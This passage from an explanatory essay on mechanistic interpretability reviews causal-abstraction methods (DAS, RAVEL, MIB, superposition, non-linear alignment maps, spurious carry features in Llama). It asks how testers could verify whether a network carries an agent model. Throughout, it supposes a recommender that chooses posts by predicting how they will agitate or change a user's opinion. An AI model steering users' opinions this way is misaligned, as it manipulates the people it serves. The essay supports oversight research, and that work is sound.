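An alignment with 16.8 million learned numbers might fit only the prompts it was learned from, so Wu and colleagues learned one on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it, unchanged, on the range 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 94 per cent on the first range and 95 on the second. The two-boundary model scored 83 per cent both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In the "True" and "False" test, however, the pattern of scores changed in the last layers at the final token, where the network turns the result of the checks into a word.

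These tests matter more than the headline score. When Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which cannot do the task, it reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The search had found directions that push the output towards "yes" or "no", and it could just as easily find ones for "dog" or "give". On the changed prompts, however, the random network's score fell to zero.

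The result doesn't explain how Alpaca compares two decimal numbers, which is most of the task. It also doesn't explain the 15 per cent of prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, since the high-level models are always correct. The two-boundary model had an IIA of 71 per cent on a thousand such prompts, so Alpaca probably uses much the same mechanism on them, but the cause of the errors is unknown.

The subspaces are also puzzlingly large. Each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the layer, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, although a yes-or-no value needs only one. The extra dimensions may hold more detailed information, such as how far the price is above the lower bound, and a subspace holding that information would pass the same swap tests. Wu and colleagues accept that even with a perfect IIA, the causal structure identified would be correct but might not be the only correct one.

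### Six facts about one city

In the price task, a swap succeeds if it changes the answer in the right way, even if it also disturbs other facts stored in the network. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for measuring this disturbance. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and lists six attributes for each of 3,552 cities: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

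Suppose a method claims to have found the subspace for "continent" in Llama 2, another 7-billion-parameter model. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but sets that subspace to its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The experimenter then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. Two scores summarise many such trials:

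- *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value.
- *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays as it was.

The overall score is the average, ½(Cause + Iso). An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 100 per cent, so the baseline for comparing results is about 50 per cent. In the table, the middle column is for entities the method did not see in training, and the last column is for new prompt wordings.

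| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Best set of single dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Best set of single dimensions, trained on Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

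Ordinary DAS is trained to find a subspace that changes the target attribute, but not to keep other attributes unchanged. Swapping the "continent" subspace it found also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to keep other attributes unchanged to the training objective. This made DAS the best method they tested, but its scores of 60 to 66 are much closer to the score for doing nothing than to a perfect score. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

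Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. The methods separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, so the cause is probably how Llama 2 represents cities rather than a flaw in any one method.

This could happen in at least two ways. The network might store country and language in overlapping directions, so that swapping one damages the other. Or it might compute the language from the country, in which case the language should change when the country does, and the Iso score penalises a correct response. A high-level model with an arrow from country to language would predict that change. An agent's variables have such arrows by design. If a recommender starts to predict that a post will agitate a user, its estimate of clicks should change too. Anyone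 testing an agent model therefore has to specify which variables should change together before counting a change as a failure.

### More features than dimensions

Overlap in storage is the greater threat to causal abstraction, and researchers have found it most often in single neurons. One polysemantic neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) studied a small language model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons are polysemantic.

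A polysemantic neuron isn't always a problem. In the earlier two-unit network, the 20-degree rotation could separate the two inputs because two dimensions had to hold only two features.

*Superposition* is the proposal that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but when n is large, it can fit far more that are almost at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, the network can tolerate the small overlaps.

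Two dimensions are enough to show the effect on a swap. A layer with two units can store three features, a, b and c, as arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the state extends along that feature's arrow and treats negative results as zero. When only b is active, the state is (−0.50, 0.87). The reading for b is 1, and the readings for a and c are −0.5, which count as zero. The next layer can read all three features correctly this way, provided that only one is active at a time.

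To swap a, whose arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the experimenter replaces the horizontal coordinate with its value from a run in which only a is active. The state in that run is (1, 0), so the swap gives (1, 0.87). The reading for a is now 1, as intended, but the reading for b has fallen to −0.50 + 0.75 = 0.25, although b stays at 1 in the high-level model. The swap would score well on RAVEL's Cause measure and poorly on its Iso measure. Rotating the layer cannot help, because two coordinates cannot be divided among three variables.

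Constructive abstraction requires a separate part of the network for each variable in the agent model. If a recommender stored its estimates for many posts in superposition, there might be no set of neurons or rotated coordinates that held only one estimate. The recommender could then fail the test even if it chose the post with the highest estimate, as in the agent model.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is one response to this problem. It is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Huang and colleagues trained one that turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. Its reconstruction is imperfect, so every swap made through it adds some error to the network. In their comparison, the SAE scored slightly worse than doing nothing would.

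### Multiple choice and months of the year

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for such methods, tested several of them on more tasks and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. DAS did best overall, and SAE features did no better than the plain dimensions of the hidden vector.

One of the tasks uses multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The high-level model works out the position of the right answer, from 1 to 4, and then outputs the letter printed there. Suppose the base question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the source question labels them W, X, Y and Z and has its right answer last. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the network output S, while replacing the letter should make it output Z. At the best layer, DAS reached an IIA of 84 per cent for the position and 99 per cent for the letter in the 8-billion-parameter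 Llama 3.1. Selecting plain dimensions gave 82 and 100, and selecting SAE features gave 67 and 94. The benchmark's variable for the carried digit in addition was harder to locate.

These are good scores for a question that real users might ask, but the high-level model represents the step from the question to the position of the right answer only as a lookup table. The test therefore shows where Llama stores its selection and how it turns that into a letter, but not how it makes the selection. In an agent model, that missing step is the choice rule. Mueller and colleagues also dropped every question that the network got wrong.

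IIA wouldn't necessarily reward a richer description of that step. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score depends only on the high-level model's output, not on its variables or functions. They replaced the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one each swap should produce, and their method matched DAS on the benchmark when both had the same training data. Two agent models that predict the same outputs for the chosen swaps will get the same score, however different they are inside. Methods with non-linear components have raised scores on the benchmark substantially, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), but a more flexible alignment map also makes a high score weaker evidence.

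*Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study of how Llama 3.1 answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", shows how a further set of swaps can separate two mechanisms that both pass the original test. The high-level model has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. DAS located the first two with an IIA above 95 per cent just before layer 18's MLP block, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. After that block, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the score for the resulting month reached 100. So the network combines the two inputs mainly in that block.

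Llama answers questions about months by adding in ordinary base 10 and converting the sum to a month in later layers. It does not count around a circle of twelve, even though its representations of the months are arranged in a circle. The evidence comes from swapping activations between different tasks. When activations from "six months after August" were moved into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama tended to output 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. Month prompts with sums of 9 and 21 both have September as the answer, but their activations produced different numbers when moved into addition. Swaps between month questions had not revealed this, because a subspace that holds 14 and a subspace that holds "February" both lead to the answer February.

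The extra variable also explains some of Llama's errors, whereas Wu and colleagues could not explain Alpaca's. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, swapping the variable into addition questions recovered the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Llama had often added correctly (10 + 20 = 30, in this example) but failed to convert the sum into the right month, June.

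### The case for reading neurons directly

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traced this addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's MLP block. The model uses the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into clusters, each of which represents the sum modulo a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. This is much tidier than superposition would suggest, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that such tidiness is typical.

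In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reconsiders the original evidence for superposition, which he helped to publish. He now thinks that he and others misread it. In the circuit they studied, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions.

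On this account, many apparent mixtures result from growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined both what activates a model's neurons and what they add to its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts simultaneously about 1 per cent of the time or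 less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do.

How few neurons matter at once is more disputed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the count per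 token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons is hard to use even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

These findings don't contradict RAVEL or the benchmark, because the word "neuron" refers to different things. Cammarata and the others study the hidden units of MLP blocks. Huang and colleagues, and Mueller and colleagues in the multiple-choice task, searched the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-style compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

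If that is right, a tester could look for an agent model's variables among MLP neurons, which at least each have an interpretable function. But in a partition, each neuron must belong to only one variable, and the "John" neuron helps recall two unrelated facts even though it has a single clear output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

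### How many variables an agent needs

In the tests described here, the largest network compared with an explicit high-level model is Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but describing neurons one at a time doesn't test whether they carry out a given algorithm together.

The high-level models are small too. The Alpaca model has two intermediate variables, and the months model has three, or four counting the sum. RAVEL covers six attributes of a city but locates each one separately and does not combine them in a computation.

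For comparison, take a recommender that chooses among n posts when a user's opinion can end up in any of m states. Its beliefs are the probabilities of each opinion after each post. The probabilities for one post add up to 1, so there are n(m − 1) independent numbers. It also needs n estimates of clicks and one choice, which makes

n(m − 1) + n + 1 = nm + 1

variables. Two posts and two opinions need 5, ten posts and three opinions need 31, and a hundred posts need 301. Real recommenders choose among far more.

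A simpler agent model with only the click estimates and the choice would need n + 1 variables, or three for two posts, which is no more than the months study handled. But that model has no variable for the user's opinion, so testing it could not show whether the network makes its choice by predicting a change of opinion, which is what someone worried about manipulation would want to know.

Whether 31 variables would fit depends on how the network stores them. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 10 to 20 variables at one token if each takes up 200 to 400 dimensions, as each of Alpaca's checks did. If each takes up 8, the number *Arithmetic in the Wild* used to represent a calendar month, all 31 need only 248. A network may also spread the variables over several tokens and layers, which makes room for more but leaves more places to search for them. Existing studies keep that search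 small. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each name, and Mueller and colleagues tried a few hand-picked tokens in the multiple-choice task.

The number of tests grows faster than the number of variables. A full check would swap every combination of variables, and 31 variables have about 2.1 billion combinations, each of which needs many pairs of inputs. Experimenters would have to test a sample of the combinations, as they already do with inputs. Complete coverage of a large model has also become less of a priority at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability researchers long aimed to decompose whole models into understandable parts but now focus more on work that can help with safety in the near term.

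The formula leaves out utility because an interchange intervention cannot locate something that is the same for every input. If a recommender values clicks in the same way for every user, a swap would replace its utility function with an identical copy. An experimenter could still infer the utility function from how the other variables respond. In the earlier example, an agitated user clicks three more times, so a swap that raises the believed probability of agitation by 0.5 should raise the estimate of clicks by 1.5.

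## Untrained networks that pass the test

Most of the searches described so far restricted the alignment map to plain neurons or rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. If the map can be any invertible function, a search can find an algorithm even in a network with random weights. Philosophers worried about a similar problem long before anyone ran such a search.

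### Does a rock compute?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical system performs any computation. For example, a program might pass through the states P, Q, P and R, while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If the rock's first and third states stand for P, its second for Q and its fourth for R, then on that view the rock has run the program.

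David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. Each part of the computation must correspond to its own part of the system, and the mapping must hold for what would have happened as well as what did. The rock fails because nothing about it determines what would have happened if the program had started in R. Constructive abstraction has the same requirements. It assigns each part a separate cluster and uses interventions to test what would have happened. In recent work on neural networks, Geiger and colleagues find a stronger version of Putnam's argument that could meet these requirements.

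### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer. The result covers all interchange interventions, including those that swap several variables at once. It needs five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
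- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every layer can lead to every answer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough for each high-level variable to have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

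These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends this result to trained transformers. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, although in practice such models still seem able to produce every word.

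The hierarchical equality task shows how the proof works, for example with the base input A, B, C, C and the source input D, D, E, F. The map in the proof gives every input its own number, say 17 for the base and 42 for the source, and writes that number into every coordinate. With one coordinate for B₁, one for B₂ and one spare, the two states become (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). Anyone with the list of inputs can look up 42, find D, D, E, F and conclude that B₁ is "equal". A sensible map would instead isolate a coordinate that records whether the first pair is equal.

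Swapping B₁ now gives (42, 17, 17). No input produces this state, because every natural state has the same number in every position. The map can therefore translate it back into any unused set of activations. The circuit predicts "yes" after this swap, so the map translates the state into activations from which the rest of the network outputs "yes". It matches the circuit's prediction for every other swap in the same way. There are always unused activations left, because the swaps can be listed one by one, while the activations that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region.

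The network passes because the map contains the circuit's predictions as a lookup table. The network only has to supply some activations that lead to "yes" and some that lead to "no". The proof needs the fifth assumption only for runs without a swap, which the map cannot alter. If every test swaps between two different inputs, the same construction gives a perfect IIA even for a network that gets every question wrong.

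### Finding the maps in practice

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured IIA on swaps not used in training. The first kind used plain neurons, the second used rotations, and the third used a non-linear, reversible neural network that they could make more complex by adding or widening layers.

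They began with the equality task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the score for the circuit with both relations fell sharply in the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues in 2023, but with a non-linear map it was close to perfect in all three layers. So the earlier conclusion that the network has merged the two relations by its third layer depends on the choice of map. When the network had random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

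Sutter and colleagues' other main task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The high-level model chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, at four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, all four had a perfect IIA under a non-linear map. After full training, only the two larger models could do the task. The search still aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models, although less accurately than before training.

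Other results show that training does make a difference. The largest Pythia model starts to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including the start, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The algorithm evidently becomes easier to find as the model learns the task, although the eight-layer map's scores do not show this.

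In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorised particular names, while the maps for the trained model used something that all the names had in common.

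Despite the theorem, the search failed for one algorithm, the high-level model of the equality task that stores only the identity of the first object. Every kind of map stayed near 50 per cent accuracy. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55 per cent even on the swaps it was trained on. The network still held the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. But in the first layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both relations were only about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for inputs that differed in at least one. The map probably lacked the capacity to separate such close inputs.

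Geiger and colleagues find it reassuring that the trivial maps were hard to learn. The maps were hard to learn for this algorithm, but not for the two relations or the indirect object.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Restricting the map to neurons doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

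The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. Each match placed the variables in different neurons or divided up their values differently. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match.

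A related search found a neuron in one part of an XOR network that can be interpreted in two ways. Its activation indicates whether the two inputs are equal if the threshold is 0.151, and whether both are 1 if the threshold is 0.397. Each interpretation belongs to a complete and consistent explanation of how that part of the network computes XOR.

These networks are an extreme case because four possible inputs allow only 16 ways to pair a base with a source, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Training a network on several functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one.

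Matching several algorithms weakens the claim that a theorem applies to a network less than a trivial match does. A network can implement both an agent model and another algorithm, and whatever follows from the agent model for the tested interventions is still true. But the two descriptions may differ on new inputs, and their equal scores give no reason to prefer either.

### Allowing only linear maps

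The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation moves all states together, so it cannot work like the lookup table, which sends each swapped state to its own destination. The usual justification is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces. This is somewhat plausible because later layers can easily use information stored this way. Geiger and colleagues list studies that have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax.

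Some networks store information nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat a list of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and using the size of the activation to record its position. If the first three positions had sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the list A, B, A would be stored as 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. The first and third symbols lie on the same line, so no rotation can put them into separate coordinates.

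A tester who allows only linear maps could miss an agent model that a network stores non-linearly, but in large language models this risk is so far hypothetical. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores this way. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate the whole circle.

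Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not contain. In the 2023 experiments, rotations raised IIA in very wide random networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that the combination imitates the hypothesized variable. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural. Some failures, such as those with the carried digit in addition, remain even when the map is linear.

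### Weighing complexity against accuracy

Another option is to allow complex maps but hold them to a stricter standard. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself rather than reveal what the network has learned. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Sutter and colleagues have no answer for alignment maps either. They are inclined to trust the rotation in the Pythia experiment because its score follows the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

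Comparing the network with random ones is a practical way to set the limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network were no different from 20 such versions, it would outscore all of them only one time in 21. By this standard, the rotation's score is some evidence, but the eight-layer map's perfect score on the trained Pythia model is not evidence as long as the names stay the same, because the untrained model scores just as well.

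The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is a weak test. Passing it shows that training put something into the network that the map can use, but a network that solved the task by a different algorithm might also pass.

### Testing the map on new cases

Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem. They say that a network does implement, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map reveals, because the map lets an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens in cases that nobody used to construct it. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because they have learned the equality circuit, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, for which a lookup table would have no entry.

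The experiment with new names is good evidence for this reply, because the same algorithm and kind of map worked on the trained model but not on the untrained one. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

However, the untrained model had already passed a test on new sentences and failed only when tested on new names. A test on new cases can reveal memorisation only if the cases are new in the right respect. Names are easy to hold out, but for a recommender, the tester would have to hold out the kinds of users and posts to which the theorem will later be applied, and the most important of these may be ones nobody has observed.

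Even though the eight-layer map succeeds on new names, the map itself could be comparing their order, because training may give all names a common format. A rotation cannot make such a comparison, so its fairly high score is better evidence about the network than the non-linear map's perfect score.

### When blocks keep their meaning

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) suggests a more precise restriction. The paper starts with a layer already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and proves that any invertible change of coordinates within a block preserves the abstraction, even if the change is non-linear. Reordering the coordinates afterwards also preserves it. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction that the blocks could support, although it may leave a particular one intact.

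The example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂, which equals x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, because x₁ and x₂ then differ exactly when x₂ is 1. This no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both y₁ and y₂.

Geiger and colleagues describe a similar circuit, which computes the first relation of the equality task and the final answer, but never the second relation. An observer can work out the second relation by comparing the other two values, so under a permissive enough map this circuit implements the original one. Many people would disagree that it does, and the result by Zaghw and colleagues supports them, because the recovered variable mixes two blocks.

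On this view, the danger comes from mixing blocks rather than from non-linearity itself. As a rule for alignment maps, this would be too strict, because it would forbid the 20-degree rotation that separated the small network's two inputs in the earlier example, which also mixes coordinates. The theorem also takes the abstraction as given, so if a trivial map produced the blocks, a safe change of coordinates would preserve that trivial abstraction.

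The result is more useful for carrying an abstraction from one network to another. Zaghw and colleagues tried this with ten small networks trained on artificial data, and kept the four that reconstructed the data well. Edits designed for a reference network had nearly the intended effect in all four. Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. On the indirect-object task, the Pythia models resembled one another, as did the GPT-2 models. Either method could save a tester from starting again with each new network, but someone would first have to establish the agent model in one network.

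*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends other safeguards, including separate clusters and swapping several variables at once, but acknowledges that they reduce the problem without eliminating it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem already covers such joint swaps.

### A utility maximiser in random weights

The same construction works for the recommender in the earlier swap test, where the political and apolitical estimates were 3 and 1 for the first user and 0 and 2 for the second. Suppose the network has random weights and chooses posts arbitrarily. An unrestricted map can turn its state for the first user into (17, 17, 17) and its state for the second into (42, 42, 42). The first coordinate stands for the political estimate and the second for the apolitical one.

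Swapping in the second user's political estimate gives (42, 17, 17). The agent model again switches to the apolitical post, so the map translates this state into activations that make the network show that post. The same method works for every swap between two different users. IIA would be perfect, and the random network would appear to be maximising expected clicks.

Checking the network's ordinary choices would expose this, because the network often shows the wrong post when nothing is swapped. But the check would not expose a network that had memorised the right post for each user, and that network would also pass every swap test under an unrestricted map.

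The theorem about control incentives makes the problem worse. Consider two agent models that choose the same posts for every user tested. One predicts how each post will change the user's opinion and how many clicks will follow. The other predicts clicks from the user's original preferences alone. A permissive enough map would find both in the same network. According to the theorem, an incentive to control the user's opinion is possible in the first model and impossible in the second, so the test could not tell anyone whether this recommender has such an incentive. (Utility functions can be trivial as well, if one may choose them so that whatever the system does counts as optimal.)

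A claim that the theorem applies to a network therefore has to specify which maps it allows. If any map is allowed, almost any network that shows the right posts counts as a click maximiser. A falsifiable claim would be that a rotation learned from some users also predicts the effect of swaps for other kinds of users, and that the same search fails on copies of the network with random weights.

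## The carried digit in two-digit addition

Allowing only linear alignment maps rules out lookup tables, but a linear map can still imitate a variable that a trained network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues find what looks like a carried digit inside Llama 3.1, but give reasons to think Llama doesn't use it to add.

### The carry hypothesis

The high-level model comes from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues and is the addition method children learn at school. The carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of that sum is the last digit of the answer, and the tens digits plus the carry give the rest.

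For 27 + 64, the ones digits add to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. An interchange intervention can use the first sum as the base and the second as the source. Setting the high-level model's carry to 0 makes it output 81, because it adds only 2 and 6 for the tens digit and keeps the 1 in the ones place. If Llama also computes a carry, replacing the activations that represent it with those from 18 + 11 should make Llama output 81 too.

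Mueller and colleagues looked for this variable with DAS. At the best layer, IIA was 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 35 per cent in Google's Gemma 2, and they suggest that neither model may have a carry variable. Llama reads 27 as a single token, so it need not work digit by digit. It could instead combine two facts about the sum, such as that it ends in 1 and is close to 90. The neurons described earlier that represent a sum modulo 2, 5 or 10 would suit this method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) decodes several steps of addition from the activations of a similar Llama model, but acknowledges that this does not show the model follows a carry procedure.

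### How a linear map can imitate a carry

Suppose one direction in a layer separates sums that carry from sums that don't, and pushing the state far enough along a second direction changes the answer by ten, whatever the sum. Neither direction is a carry variable. The network may never use the first to choose its answer, and the second may be unrelated to the ones digits. An alignment map can still combine them, so that a swap reads from the first direction and writes to the second.

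In an imaginary network, let d be a state's position along the separating direction and s its position along the steering direction. Sums that carry have a d between 0.5 and 0.6, and the others have a d between −0.6 and −0.5. For every sum, s lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The answer goes up by ten if s rises above 1, goes down by ten if s falls below −1, and otherwise stays the same. The value of d has no effect on the answer.

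Now let the alignment map re-express each state as

u = d, v = s − 2d,

and suppose that u holds the carry. The sum 27 + 64 has d = 0.5 and s = 0.1, so its v is −0.9. The sum 18 + 11 has d = −0.5 and s = 0. To swap the supposed carry, the experimenter sets u to −0.5 and leaves v alone. Translating back gives s = v + 2u = −1.9, which is below −1, so the network answers 81. Two more swaps come out right as well (the source in the last row has d = 0.6):

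| Base | Source | s after the swap | Network | Carry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | −1.9 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 2.0 | 39 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 45 | 0.3 | 91 | 91 |

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever three conditions hold:

- Some direction steers the output.
- Some other direction separates the inputs into the two groups.
- The natural states are far enough from the steering thresholds, compared with how widely each group spreads along the separating direction.

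The third condition ensures that a single multiplier (2 in the example) can push a state over the threshold when base and source belong to different groups, without doing so when they belong to the same group. In symbols,

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × separation).

Here the gap (the smallest distance from any natural state to a steering threshold) is 0.8, and the spread (the width of a group along d) is 0.1. The max (the largest natural size of s) is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the separation (each group's smallest distance from zero) is 0.5. The left side is 8 and the right side is 1.2, so any multiplier between them works.

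A rotation has no multiplier, so in this example it can move s by at most slightly more than half of the difference in d. That takes 27 + 64 to about −0.45 and leaves the answer at 91. Rotations still aren't safe, because a second theorem in the same paper shows that a rotation can also join the two directions under stricter conditions. If the groups in the example were at least 2 from zero instead of 0.5, a rotation would be enough.

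### The swap works, but so does deletion

The map rotates Llama's whole state at the last token, then applies another linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaces only one of those two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map on 34,400 pairs of sums that Llama solves correctly and tested it on 1,000 others. A rotation alone could not align the carry reliably. With the second transformation, the swaps changed Llama's answers as the carry model predicts, most successfully at layer 20.

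This alone doesn't prove the carry is spurious, since Llama might store a real one in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore used *ablation*, removing the two-dimensional subspace from the state at layer 20 and letting the network finish. Ablation tests whether the subspace is necessary for correct answers, whereas a swap tests whether changing it is enough to change the answer. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead gave an average of 99.12 per cent.

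Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a network that lost its only carry variable and treated every sum as having no carry would get nearly half of the sums wrong. Accuracy actually fell by 0.3 points. That is more than twice the variation of 0.13 points among the random subspaces, so the subspace may play a small part in addition. But it cannot play the part that the carry model describes unless something else in the network takes over that role when the subspace is disrupted.

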